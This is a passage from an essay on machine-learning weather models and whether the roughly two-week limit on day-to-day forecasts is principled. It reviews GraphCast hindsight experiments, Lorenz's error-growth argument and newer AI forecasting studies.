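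Some evidence doesn't depend on benchmarks. A chess match between a computer and the world champion has a clear result, and a proof checker can confirm a new theorem that was in no model's training data. Weather forecasts are an especially good case, because no model can have memorised next week's weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that AI models outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures, and that leading forecasting centres are putting them into regular use.

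The same models struggle with extremes unlike anything in their records, roughly as Landgrebe and Smith would expect, but they can sometimes predict an event that is new to one region by learning from similar events elsewhere. Each of these kinds of evidence is narrow, because a machine that forecasts rain well may be unable to do anything else.

### An unsettled case: the two-week limit on weather forecasts

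Meteorologists have long held that nobody can forecast day-to-day weather more than about two weeks ahead. They often credit the limit to Edward Lorenz, who argued in 1969 that small errors in measuring today's weather eventually ruin any forecast. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) trace the two-week figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, in which errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

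Steady doubling doesn't produce a fixed limit. If the starting error is E₀ and a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches E₁, the forecast lasts

T = 5 × log₂(E₁/E₀) days

so halving the starting error always gains five more days. Lorenz's argument was that errors grow faster at smaller scales. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that an error 1,000 kilometres wide takes 7 days to ruin a forecast, that an error half as wide takes 3.5 days to grow to 1,000 kilometres, and that each further halving of the width adds half as much time again. The total is 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + …, which never exceeds 14 days, however small the first error is.

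Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a weather model that learned from records of past weather. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020 and compared each one with what happened. They calculated how to change the starting conditions to reduce the error, ran the forecast again, and repeated this many times over longer and longer periods. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every forecast. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, some skill lasted for about 33 days, and the forecasts remained useful by a common standard for 27.5 days.

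The researchers needed to know the later weather to find the starting conditions that predicted it, so none of these was an ordinary forecast. They claim only that such starting conditions exist, and leave open whether anyone could find them in time to be useful. They also define the limit as the point after which changing the starting conditions no longer reduces the error, whereas earlier researchers usually defined it as the time two almost identical states of the atmosphere take to become as different as those on two random days.

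The two-week claim is narrower than it sounds once we ask what it holds fixed. It concerns day-to-day weather, and some slower changes can be predicted further ahead. Dong and Mengaldo (2026) built *S2S-JEPA*, an AI model that predicts only these slower changes. It did about as well as the leading European physics-based system, and better on several measures for weeks five and six. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) likewise argues that the limit applies to predicting the full state of the atmosphere rather than selected parts of it. It cites Vonich and Hakim's result in support, but their error score covered nearly everything GraphCast predicts, so the result isn't a clear example of predicting selected parts.

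For long-range weather forecasting, it is useful to ask whether the argument for a limit also applies to humans. Lorenz's reasoning is about how much anyone can learn from imperfect measurements, so it applies equally to people and machines and doesn't support the claim that human ability is the limit of what AI can learn. Looking for a natural system that already makes such forecasts doesn't help, because the atmosphere takes a month to produce next month's weather and no animal is known to forecast that far ahead.

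More resources have improved weather forecasts less and less. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that cutting the error in a forecast's starting conditions to a tenth would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics only to about 15 days. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models also do well for up to about 15 days, and that some of the nine tested became unstable or failed to follow the seasons in year-long runs. A principled limit would produce this pattern, but so might a poor choice of training method. Dong and Mengaldo blame the decline after two weeks largely on training that rewards models for predicting fine details that are unpredictable that far ahead.

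Vonich and Hakim propose a single change, better starting conditions, but their own checks make it less clear that they found them. When they gave GraphCast's improved starting conditions to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, Pangu-Weather's error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of the changes to the starting conditions therefore probably compensated for GraphCast's mistakes rather than for mistakes in the measurements.

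In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting conditions fixed and adjusted GraphCast, again with hindsight. The forecasts improved by a similar amount, so the improvement alone can't show whether the errors came from the starting conditions or the model. They then adjusted both, but accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. The gap between the two models' average improvements shrank from 64% to 10%. The new starting conditions may therefore be closer to the real weather, though they were still chosen with hindsight.

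Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite the 2025 result as part of an open debate and give a reason to doubt that AI models can measure the atmosphere's limit. In physics-based models, tiny errors grow enormously within a day or two. In most AI models they grow much more slowly, because the training data leave out small, fast processes. The researchers compared four versions of Pangu-Weather, with time steps ranging from one hour to 24 hours. With the shortest steps, the growth of small errors was much closer to that in physics-based models, but useful forecasts lasted only 2 days instead of 9.3. GraphCast's simulated atmosphere may therefore be easier to predict than the real one.

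Vonich and Hakim suggest that small errors may have only a weak effect on large weather systems, in which case AI models lose little by leaving that effect out. Their forecasts support this because they followed the real weather of 2020, not just another run of the model. But a forecast can be right for the wrong reasons if someone who already knows how the weather turned out chooses its starting conditions.

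If Lorenz was right about small errors, some limit on forecasting day-to-day weather is principled, but nobody has shown that it is two weeks. Good single forecasts are now useful for nine or ten days, and the gap between that and the principled limit, wherever it lies, is practical. The most convincing evidence that the limit is longer than two weeks would be a series of forecasts that people issued in advance, using only the measurements they had at the time, and that were still useful after three or four weeks.
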